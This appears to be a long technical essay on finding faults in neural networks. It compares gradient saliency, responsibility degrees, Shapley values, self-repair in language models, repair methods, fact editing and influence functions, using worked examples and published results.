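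Suppose a filter has four weights with gradients of 0.02, −0.06, 0.01 and −0.03, which have an average size of 0.03. If the filter's mean over all the images is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, its saliency is 4. If an early filter has an average gradient of 0.30, a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.04, its saliency is 0.5. The first filter is the stronger candidate, although its average gradient is a tenth as large.

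Levin and colleagues tested the method on photographs misclassified by ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Switching off the 100 most salient filters for each photograph lowered the network's confidence in its wrong answer by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for 100 random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, 12 per cent. They also tried a single training step on one misclassified photograph, changing only some of the filters. Changing the 150 most salient, about 0.6 per cent of the total, corrected as many mistakes as changing the whole network.

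Switching filters off left at least 88 per cent of the mistakes in place, which suggests that most of them do not come from a few filters the network could do without. The training step suggests that changing a tiny fraction of the filters is enough to correct mistakes. Both results can hold because ablation tests whether the network would be right without those filters, whereas a training step tests whether small changes to them could make it right. If the network needs a filter, adjusting it may correct a mistake that removing it would not.

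The second test is also easier to pass, because the researchers chose each step to lower the loss on a particular image and then counted corrections on the same image. Changing filters where the loss is unusually steep should lower the loss, and Levin and colleagues themselves call this comparison a sanity check. They also looked at the ten misclassified images in a separate test set with the most similar saliency. The step helped these more when it changed salient filters than when it changed random ones. This is better evidence that related mistakes depend on the same filters, although images with similar gradients are likely to benefit from similar changes anyway.

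Neither result shows that the salient filters are faulty. If a soft tyre makes a car drift to the left, a small turn of the steering wheel corrects it because steering affects direction more than most other parts do, but the steering may be working perfectly. Similarly, a steep gradient shows that changing a filter would make a difference, not that the filter is faulty. Levin and colleagues found that switching off salient filters also lowered the network's confidence when its answer was right, as one would expect if those filters were simply important for the image.

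They also found that saliency was higher on average for misclassified images, and took this as a sign that salient filters are the malfunctioning ones. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer tends to raise gradients throughout the network, whether or not any filter is at fault. With the usual loss for classifiers, the loss gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Its size is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.8 when p is 0.2. Gradients in earlier layers are computed from the gradients at the output, so they tend to be larger too.

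When features A and B are both present in the six-weight network, each has a readout of 0.5 instead of 1. The gradient of the squared error is (−1, −1.73) for arrow A, the same for arrow B, and zero for arrow C, because the ReLU has cut off C's readout. The gradient therefore points to arrows A and B as possible causes. Likewise, it points to B and C when the network fails on features B and C, and to A and C when it fails on A and C. Each arrow is a possible cause of two of the three failures, so the gradients don't single out any one arrow as responsible.

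A training step on A and B with a learning rate of 0.05 raises both readouts to 0.72, which corrects the missed pair. But it also turns both arrows further away from C, so C's readout falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when it occurs with either A or B. Ranking components by gradient will always put one first, even when the failure is caused by a missing dimension.

### Degrees of responsibility

The ordinary test of a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that this test breaks down when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory. They instead count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some of the other votes had changed. Its degree of responsibility is

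1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. After an 11–0 victory, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 victory, every winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The full definition adds conditions to exclude spurious causes, which have a degree of 0. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

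Suppose a classifier reports any class with a score of at least 0.50, and a photograph of a dog gets a score of 0.60 for "cat". A hundred units each add 0.006 to that score. Removing one leaves it at 0.594, so an engineer who tested the units one by one would find none of them responsible. Removing any sixteen leaves 0.504, and removing any seventeen leaves 0.498, so the classifier no longer reports "cat". Removing a particular unit changes the answer only after sixteen others are gone, so each unit has a degree of responsibility of 1/17.

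Removing any set of seventeen units from the hundred corrects the answer, and there are more than six quintillion such sets. An engineer who found one might mistake it for the faulty part, although any other would have worked just as well. Chockler and Halpern note that low degrees of responsibility go with fault tolerance. Here the redundancy preserves the wrong answer, which persists after the loss of any sixteen units for the same reason that an over-provisioned network keeps working after a few neurons crash.

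A component can have a high degree of responsibility for an error without being faulty. Suppose that one unit added 0.204 to the score for "cat" and the other 99 added 0.004 each. Removing the strong unit would leave 0.396 and correct the answer, so its degree of responsibility would be 1. But it might be a whisker detector that helps the classifier recognise thousands of real cats. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility, and judging fault would also require a standard for what the unit should have done.

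### Shapley values

Degrees of responsibility are not shares, and in the network with a hundred equal units they add up to about 5.9. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does divide a total. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to share out a reward among players who had earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the parts of a network:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

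Here n is the number of units, V(S) is some measure of how the network performs when only the units in S are switched on, and the sum runs over every set S that excludes unit i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. An equivalent method is to switch the units on one at a time, record how much V changes when unit i is switched on, and average that change over all possible orders.

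The value gives equal shares to any two units that have the same effect in every combination. If V is the score for "cat", each of the hundred equal units gets 0.006. If V is 1 when the network reports a cat and 0 when it does not, each gets 0.01.

| | A hundred equal units | One strong unit and 99 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Score after removing the strongest unit | 0.594 | 0.396 |
| Fewest removals that correct the answer | 17 | 1 |
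| Degree of responsibility | 1/17 each | 1 for the strong unit, 1/26 for each weak one |
| Shapley share of the score | 0.006 each | 0.204 for the strong unit, 0.004 for each weak one |
| Shapley share of the wrong answer | 0.01 each | 0.26 for the strong unit, about 0.0075 for each weak one |

The strong unit's Shapley value, its share of the wrong answer, is only 0.26, although removing the unit is enough to correct the answer. The unit pushes the score past the threshold only when at least 74 weak units are already on, which happens in 26 of its 100 possible positions in the order in which units are switched on. The weak units also receive credit because the strong unit could not have produced the wrong answer alone.

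The degree of responsibility can mislead in the opposite way, because it depends only on the smallest set that includes a unit. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, which could be three filters. Suppose removing filter 3 together with either filter 1 or filter 2 corrects an answer, and nothing less does. All three filters have a degree of 1/2, even though both corrections require removing filter 3. The Shapley value gives filter 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

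Real networks can be far less even than the hundred equal units. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for all 17,216 filters of an image classifier by sampling, because there are far too many sets to try. Accuracy fell from 74 to 38 per cent when they switched off the top ten filters, and to 8 per cent with the top twenty off. Switching off twenty random filters changed nothing. They also trained a network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. This network still worked after they removed the filters with the lowest values, almost half the total, but not after they removed the top thirty.

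Ghorbani and Zou also applied the method to a failure in a network that classified faces by gender, which was right for only 54.7 per cent of black women in a test set. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9 per cent and raised average accuracy over the whole test set from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy on the kind of faces used in training fell only slightly. They call the filters they switched off "culprit" filters and compare finding them to finding which part of a car has broken down.

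This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary trained network can have a failure that depends on a few parts. But the comparison with a car goes too far. If the network was too ready to answer "man", removing almost any filters that favoured that answer would have improved its results for women, even if those filters were doing something useful. To test whether the removed filters were faulty, one would need to remove others that favour "man" equally strongly and see whether that helps as much.

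In Ghorbani and Zou's experiment with adversarial examples, switching off sixteen filters cut an attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 74 to 67 per cent. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could still design a successful attack, so removing the filters that the original attack had exploited did not remove the weakness.

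### Parts that compensate

When one unit of a language model is removed, the remaining units often change their behaviour, which the examples so far have assumed does not happen. The layers of a transformer language model contain attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and blocks of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its scores for the next word from the final total. Researchers can therefore measure a component's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to a word's score, and compare this with how far the score falls when they remove the component.

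McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the fall was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a component might also disrupt later ones that use its output. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model unfinished statements of fact, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". In the examples they describe, when they removed an attention layer that raised the right word's score, a later attention layer raised it more than before. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lowered the leading word's score also lowered it less.

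Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. A transformer divides the running total by a number proportional to its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2 per cent. The score becomes 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69,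 so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Researchers know which attention heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small back each other up on one task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads contribute heavily to that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. The paper also proves that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant component, so no ranking based on those measurements could distinguish them.

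One remedy is to measure each head's effect with and without the main heads present, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking obtained from the intact model. But the analyst must already know which heads are the main ones.

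Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensating parts switch on at all. They argue that these parts oppose the main signal all along, and that removing the signal merely releases them. To test this, they weakened the signal in steps instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed, a later unit's contribution should follow a straight line:

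contribution = own + γλ

For example, a unit with an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is removed. An experimenter who compared only those two states might think the unit had changed its behaviour to compensate for the lost signal, but it followed the same rule in both. Of 81 units that the signal could reach in four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at signal strengths the researchers had not used to fit them.

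Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have not settled the question, because they tested mainly one true-or-false task and chose their units for having weights linked to words for truth and falsity. But on either account, an engineer cannot rule out a component as responsible just because removing it changes little.

The same problem can hide the source of a failure. Suppose a network wrongly answers "cat" with a score of 0.60. Unit P contributes 0.12 of that score, and unit Q adds 0.10 only when P is off. Removing P leaves 0.58 and removing Q leaves 0.60, so the answer is still wrong in both cases. Removing both leaves 0.48 and corrects the answer. Testing a hundred units one at a time would miss this pair. Testing every pair takes 4,950 trials, and testing every group of three takes another 161,700, so engineers need some idea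 of which units to test together.

### Lesions and the locality assumption

Long before researchers ablated language models, neuropsychologists faced a similar problem in deciding whether a damaged brain area had been responsible for an ability the patient lost. Martha Farah, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994) that attributing the ability to that area depends on what she called the locality assumption. On this assumption, damage to one part leaves the others working as before, so the patient's behaviour shows the normal system minus that part.

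One of her examples was a small neural network that stored visual and functional knowledge about living and non-living things. Damaging its visual units mainly impaired its knowledge of living things, including knowledge of what they do. The network had no separate store for living things, though someone who saw only the symptoms might have inferred one. Its knowledge of living things relied more heavily on visual information, and losing the visual part impaired the rest.

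In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested lesions on a system that engineers understand completely, the chip from an early home computer. They simulated the chip and removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors did general jobs, such as addition, that the game happened to need in a way the others did not. Similarly, a filter whose removal stops a classifier from missing dogs is not necessarily a filter for missing dogs.

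Ablation can mislead even if the locality assumption fails only in part, though the assumption may hold well enough for some purposes. In the examples McGrath and colleagues describe, removing one attention layer barely changed the direct effects of most other attention layers, apart from the one that compensated. An engineer can check whether the assumption holds by recording what the other components do before and after an ablation, which neuropsychologists could rarely do with their patients.

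### A backdoor for comparison

Responsibility is easier to trace when someone has tampered with a network that used to work. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, and to handle other images normally. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, trained classifiers on clean images and then continued training with backdoored images added, so they could compare each network with a copy from before the attack.

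They gave both copies the same image with the trigger and used a fast approximation to estimate the Shapley value of each activation. They ranked the layers by the average difference between the copies, then ranked the neurons or filters within the top layers the same way. In one classifier, the largest differences were in the last two layers, and two of the later filter layers also stood out.

In another classifier, adjusting the top-ranked neurons cut the backdoor's success rate by 99 per cent, while adjusting the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut it by only 0.5 per cent. The reduction therefore depended on which neurons were adjusted. This does not show that the attack first took effect in the top-ranked neurons, because a change in an early layer also alters what later layers receive.

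The clean copy makes this possible because it provides a standard for each neuron. If a neuron contributed 0.1 to the attacker's chosen answer before the attack and 0.9 afterwards, an engineer has good reason to call the new behaviour a fault. A classifier that has never recognised a dog in front of a bicycle has no such standard. If an earlier checkpoint had recognised such dogs, engineers could compare the two versions in the same way.

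Sun and colleagues also tried to repair a network that had learned to treat people differently by race when predicting their incomes. Adjusting the top-ranked neurons reduced this unfairness by 91 per cent, but adjusting random ones still reduced it by 36 per cent, and adjusting the lowest-ranked ones by 17 per cent. One would expect this if responsibility is spread more widely for the unfairness than for the backdoor. But the income network also had a different design and task, so its neurons may instead have been better able to make up for one another.

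### Evidence that no part is responsible

A search that finds no responsible part may have missed one. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame averages responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. Similarly, when a search leaves ten filters equally suspect, a single unidentified filter may be responsible. In the network with a hundred equal units, however, each unit has a degree of responsibility of 1/17, and knowing everything about the network would not change that.

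Engineers can judge how much a failed search means by first testing the method on networks in which they have planted a fault. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that some filter is responsible and that none is, and the method wrongly identifies a filter in 5 per cent of networks where none is responsible. If it finds 90 per cent of planted faults, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a filter is responsible from 50 to about 10 per cent. If it finds only 30 per cent, the probability is still about 42 per cent. Both results may be too low, because a planted fault such as a backdoor is probably easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

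Removing random groups of units provides more direct evidence. In the network with a hundred equal units, removing any seventeen corrects the answer. In the network with one strong unit, removing a random seventeen corrects the answer only if they include that unit, which happens 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the score is still 0.532. So if removing the top-ranked group does no better than removing random groups of the same size, there is little reason to single it out.

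In a real network, the random groups should also affect the output about as strongly as the suspected components do. Otherwise, the suspected components may do better only because they are more influential. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the backup heads. When they removed sets of three other heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the main three, their method ranked the backups no better than chance, so the backups were specific to the main three.

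To get a convincing negative result, engineers would need to use a method that reliably finds planted faults, remove suspects in groups as well as singly, look for backups, and find that the suspects do no better than equally influential alternatives. They could then conclude that no small group of filters is responsible for the failure on the kinds of image they tested. That conclusion would apply only to filters. A hundred units that each add 0.006 might all be responding to a single pattern of activity in the layer before, and engineers who tested only individual units would not have tested that pattern.

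## Using repair to test where the fault lies

A mechanic often finds a fault by working out what has to change for the failure to stop. Engineers can try the same thing on a network, and on this proposal the fault is whatever must be changed to remove the failure. They do not need to know what any of the network's parts should have done. Ablation only switches a part off, whereas a repair can give it any value, so repair can also identify parts that the network needs but that would work better with different settings.

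### Relative correctness

*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) makes the proposal precise for ordinary software. It defines a program's competence domain as the set of inputs on which the program meets its specification. One program is strictly more correct than another if its competence domain contains every input in the other's and at least one more. A part, or a set of parts, is a fault if replacing it could make the program strictly more correct. This definition suits neural networks because it requires a standard for the whole program but not for its parts.

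One example is a program that should add up items 1 to N of a list but adds up items 0 to N − 1. It gives the right total only when item 0 happens to equal item N. A programmer can make the loop start and stop one place later, or leave the loop alone and have it add the next item each time. Either repair is enough, and once one is made, the code the other would have changed is no longer a fault. Making both would break the program again. Changing only the loop's start or only its end brings no improvement, so neither is a fault by itself.

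The six-weight network initially gets four of the eight possible inputs right. Turning arrow B from 120 to 90 degrees puts it at right angles to A, so when A and B occur together, each has a readout of 1 and the network correctly reports both. It still gets the original four inputs right, so the change makes it strictly more correct, and arrow B is a fault.

Turning arrow A from 0 to 30 degrees fixes the same pair, so A is also a fault, and by symmetry so is C. But turning B towards A also turns it away from C, and the readouts for the pair B and C fall from 0.5 to 0.13. Turning A towards B causes the same drop for the pair A and C. Neither drop counts under relative correctness, because the network already failed on those pairs.

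| Change to the network | Inputs right, out of 8 | Inputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | All three pairs; all three features |
| B turned from 120 to 90 degrees | 5 | A and C; B and C; all three features |
| A turned from 0 to 30 degrees | 5 | A and C; B and C; all three features |
| All arrows a tenth longer | 7 | All three features |
| A's first weight changed from 1 to −0.8 | 7 | B and C |
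| A third dimension, with arrows at right angles | 8 | None |

Changing a single weight from 1 to −0.8 fixes three of the four failures by reversing arrow A and shortening it. This does not show that training set the weight wrongly, because reversing and shortening B or C works equally well. The repaired network also fails in a worse way when B and C are both present, because it reports A, the only absent feature. If each feature is present in one input out of twenty, the repaired network's average loss is nearly ten times that of the triangle.

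Diallo and colleagues point out that any definition of a fault assumes a choice about how finely to divide the program. If the parts are single weights, which ones count as faults also depends on the coordinates. B's first weight is a fault, because changing it from −0.5 to −0.1 fixes A and B together. B's second weight is not a fault, because no new value fixes anything without breaking something else. Rotating all three arrows by 90 degrees leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the second weight is then a fault and the first is not.

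The network cannot get all eight inputs right, whatever the directions and lengths of its three arrows. Suppose it could, with some choice of the six weights and a cut-off of T, which must be above zero. Three arrows in a plane are always linearly dependent, so there are numbers u, v and w, not all zero, with uA + vB + wC = 0. When all three features are present, the network stores S = A + B + C, and the readouts A·S, B·S and C·S must all be at least T. But u(A·S) + v(B·S) + w(C·S) = 0, so u, v and w cannot all have the same sign. One arrow, say C, must therefore equal pA + qB, with p and q both at least zero.

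Suppose only A and B are present. Their readouts must be at least T, and C's must be below T. Since C's readout is p times A's plus q times B's, it is at least (p + q)T, so p + q must be less than 1. When C occurs alone, its readout is C·C = p(A·C) + q(B·C). Both A·C and B·C must be below T, or the network would falsely detect A or B. Since p + q is less than 1, C's readout is also below T, so the network fails to detect C, which contradicts the assumption.

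The same reasoning applies if each feature has its own cut-off. A complete repair must therefore change the design, for example by adding a dimension, even though every arrow is a fault under relative correctness.

### Repairs that break something else

Under relative correctness, a repair must preserve every correct output, which is a strict condition for a large network. Suppose a classifier gets 31 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and a repair corrects 12 of these but introduces errors on 5 others. Accuracy rises from 96.9 to 97.6 per cent, yet the repaired classifier is not strictly more correct, so this repair does not identify a fault. Without the condition, the definition would be too broad, because any weight would be a fault if some other value gave slightly better accuracy, and training rarely leaves every weight at its best value.

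*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repairs correct and how much they break. It tested 16 methods on five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network that recognises handwritten digits to a 249-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Six methods adjust the whole model, usually by further training. Two work on particular layers or structures, and eight first pick out neurons or weights that seem responsible for the failures.

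| What the method changes | Average relative change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Test inputs newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Whole-model methods corrected about twice as many mistakes as the others. Their advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the results exclude cases in which accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent, all five of which used whole-model methods. If each case has equal weight, counting those five at −10 per cent would lower the average change in accuracy for whole-model methods from +0.17 to about −1.5 per cent.

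Repairs also worked less well on more complex networks. Apricot, a whole-model method, corrected over 70 per cent of the digit reader's mistakes and raised its accuracy. On a 69-layer classifier it corrected only 2.62 per cent and slightly lowered accuracy. Its use on the largest network was one of the five cases left out. Only 11 of the 63 usable combinations of method and network corrected more than 5 per cent of mistakes without reducing accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods.

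You et al. also measured robustness to adversarial examples, fairness between groups, and backward compatibility, meaning how many previously right answers a repair spoils. No method was in the top group on every measure. HUDD, which retrains a network on examples that resemble its typical failures, had some of the best gains in accuracy but made every network it was tried on less robust. GenMuNN was among the methods that spoiled the fewest right answers, almost none, but it corrected no mistakes in four of the five networks.

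You et al. suggest that whole-model repairs do better because changing individual neurons disrupts the way neurons work together. That would fit failures spread over many units. But whole-model methods also have more weights to adjust, and some use extra training data, so they could do better for those reasons, wherever the fault lies. Levin et al. found that a single training step on 0.6 per cent of a classifier's filters can correct many individual mistakes.

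### Searching only the last layer

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, one of the neuron-level methods. Arachne starts from inputs that the network gets wrong. For each weight in the last layer, it calculates the gradient of the loss and the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives. It keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each wrong input, and then drops any weight that another one beats on both measures. If three weights score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for gradient and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for impact, it drops only the third, because the second beats it on both.

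Arachne then searches for better values of the chosen weights by particle swarm optimisation, starting with 100 candidate settings. At each step, every candidate moves towards a mixture of the best setting it has reached and the best that any candidate has reached. A setting scores higher for correcting the wrong answers and for preserving 200 right ones.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image classifiers whose training they had cut short. It corrected a single wrong answer in 20, 37 and 63 per cent of attempts, while the same search on randomly chosen last-layer weights never succeeded. In one classifier, Arachne reduced the most common mistake, labelling cats as dogs, by 27.5 per cent on the training images and 21.3 per cent on the test images. It did so partly by making the classifier label more images as cats overall, including some dogs that it had not labelled as cats before.

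Arachne searches only the last layer, so all the weights it identifies are there. The search is restricted because adjusting all of a network's weights at once would take a lot of computation, as *NeuRecover* (2022) explains. Suppose damage to an early filter halves a fur detector's activation from 1.0 to 0.5. A last-layer weight of 0.8 then contributes 0.4 to the score for "dog" instead of 0.8. Doubling that weight to 1.6 restores the old score, even though the weight was never damaged.

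Because the random weights also came from the last layer, the random comparison shows only that some last-layer weights are easier to repair with than others, not that the last layer is a better place for repair than an earlier one. Sohn and colleagues use the word "fault" for convenience and leave open whether a misbehaving network contains one. They don't expect Arachne to help when the network's architecture is unsuitable.

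The list of suspect weights also changes with the standard used to judge the network. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) adapt this kind of repair to biased classifiers in *FairFLRep*, looking for the weights that contribute most to unequal results between groups. An engineer who ran both methods on the same network could get two different lists, one for accuracy and one for fairness.

### Many fixes for one training program

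The fault may be in the program that trains the network, for example a learning rate that is too high or an unsuitable loss function. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools that look for such faults, along with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, on 22 faulty training programs. Thirteen had a planted fault, and the other nine came from questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow.

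The main measure was recall, the share of a program's true faults that a tool identifies. If a program has a wrong learning rate and a wrong loss function, and the tool identifies only the loss function, its recall is 0.5. When each program had one accepted fix, DeepFD, the best of the four specialised tools, had an average recall of 0.31.

The researchers then looked for other fixes that worked at least as well as the accepted one. Starting from the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times, and continued from the versions that performed at least as well as before. On average they found 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. When they counted these as right answers too, DeepFD's average recall rose to 0.61. GPT-4's recall was much higher, at 0.84 without the alternatives and 0.91 with them, although some of the Stack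 Overflow posts may have been in its training data.

Part of this rise was inevitable because Kim and colleagues compared each tool's answer with the closest accepted fix, so a longer list of fixes could only raise recall. But a different workable change is still useful, so marking a tool wrong for identifying one would also be misleading.

The planted faults show that a successful repair does not always identify what went wrong. In one program for recognising handwritten digits, the planted fault was a wrong learning rate, and the researchers found 240 other sets of settings that did at least as well as restoring the original rate. The learning rate is still what went wrong, because the program worked until someone changed it. A program that has never worked has no such history to favour one fix over the others.

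### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Research on editing facts in language models is a more direct test because it compares where a model seems to hold a fact with where changing the fact works. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to its representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copied some of the original activations back into the disrupted run and measured how far the probability recovered. If restoring five neighbouring layers brought it back to 0.5, that would recover about 54 per cent of the lost probability. A large recovery suggests that the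 restored layers carry the fact.

They then edited the model with ROME, a method that alters one layer's weights to make the model give a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 achieves 0.81 of a possible 0.9, so it scores 90 per cent. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should have worked better in layers with strong tracing effects.

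ROME's edits were not more successful where tracing found stronger signs of the fact. In the layer that ROME normally edits, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits, and in most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

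The scores were so close to the maximum that little variation was left for tracing to explain, so Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to recover the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. They conclude that tracing shows where information passes through a model, which is a different matter from where an intervention can change the output.

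In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) went further by looking for the best possible edit at each place. Earlier researchers had chosen 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter language model because the activations of those heads helped distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 randomly chosen heads and found it much less effective, which seemed to confirm that the original 16 were special.

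They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to produce truthful answers. Editing the original 16 heads this way worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the fully tuned model, and none of those five heads had stood out in the original search.

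The first comparison had therefore measured how well a crude edit suited certain heads. Arachne's random comparison may have the same weakness, since a better search might succeed with weights where particle swarm optimisation failed. Wang and Veitch did find that the original 16 heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so those heads may have a special connection with what the model treats as true. But their experiment covers only one behaviour in one model. A strong enough edit can also create a new behaviour in a part of the model that had no role in the old one.

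### Faults in the training data

Buda and colleagues treat the training sample, the training engine and the model as one system, so removing or correcting a training example can also count as a repair. Testing every example directly would require removing each in turn and retraining, which for a million examples means a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from a single trained network. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

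Let θ be the network's parameters after training on n examples, and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. The estimated change in the loss on a test example t when z is left out of training is

(1/n) × ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A parameter change counts for less if it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. A negative result means removing z should help.

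A simple example is a model that outputs its single weight, w, for every input. Nine training examples have the value 1, and a tenth is mislabelled as 6. Training with a squared loss sets w to the average, 1.5. On a test example whose correct value is 0, the loss is 2.25 and its gradient is 3. The mislabelled example has a gradient of 2 × (1.5 − 6) = −9, and H is 2. The formula estimates that removing this example would change the test loss by (1/10) × 3 × ½ × (−9) = −1.35. Retraining without it would set w to 1 and reduce the test loss to 1, an actual change of −1.25. For each of the other nine examples, the formula gives +0.15, so the mislabelled example is the only one whose removal is estimated to reduce the loss.

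The method works less well for large networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse. Even the six-weight network violates this assumption, because its loss stays the same when all its arrows rotate together. Engineers usually make H invertible by adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry, but the estimates then depend partly on that number. H also has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so researchers have to approximate the calculation.

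In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Bae and colleagues argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that in neural networks the estimates correspond better to a different experiment, in which the parameters and predictions must stay close to those of the trained network. If so, an influence score can still help explain the trained network, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a training example and retraining from scratch.

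Even perfect influence estimates would have some of the same limits as other repairs. If fifty photographs all carry the same wrong label, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, just as removing one of a hundred equal units did. An influence function can also only score examples in the training set. If a classifier misses dogs in front of bicycles because nobody collected such photographs, the ranking will still put some existing photograph first, perhaps a correctly labelled picture of a bicycle.

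### Comparing repairs in different places

A successful repair shows that changing a particular part is enough to remove a failure. It doesn't show that the part caused the failure, or that changing another part wouldn't have worked as well. Engineers can test whether other parts would have worked by putting the same effort into repairing them. Suppose they tune one layer of the classifier that misses dogs, and in new photographs it then finds 40 of 100 dogs it would previously have missed. If equal tuning of each other layer recovers between 35 and 45, there is no reason to single out the layer they tuned first. If tuning any other layer recovers at most 5, the failure is much easier to correct in the layer they tuned first. That layer could still be compensating for damage elsewhere, like the last-layer weight that made up for the weakened fur detector.

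Failed repairs can narrow down the fault's location further, but only if the search was thorough. For the six-weight network, a proof rules out every setting of the weights. Nobody can try every setting of a large network's weights, but the activations sometimes rule out a whole class of repairs. If a photograph with a dog and one without produce exactly the same activations just before the last layer, no change to the last layer can give them different outputs, so a repair has to change an earlier layer.

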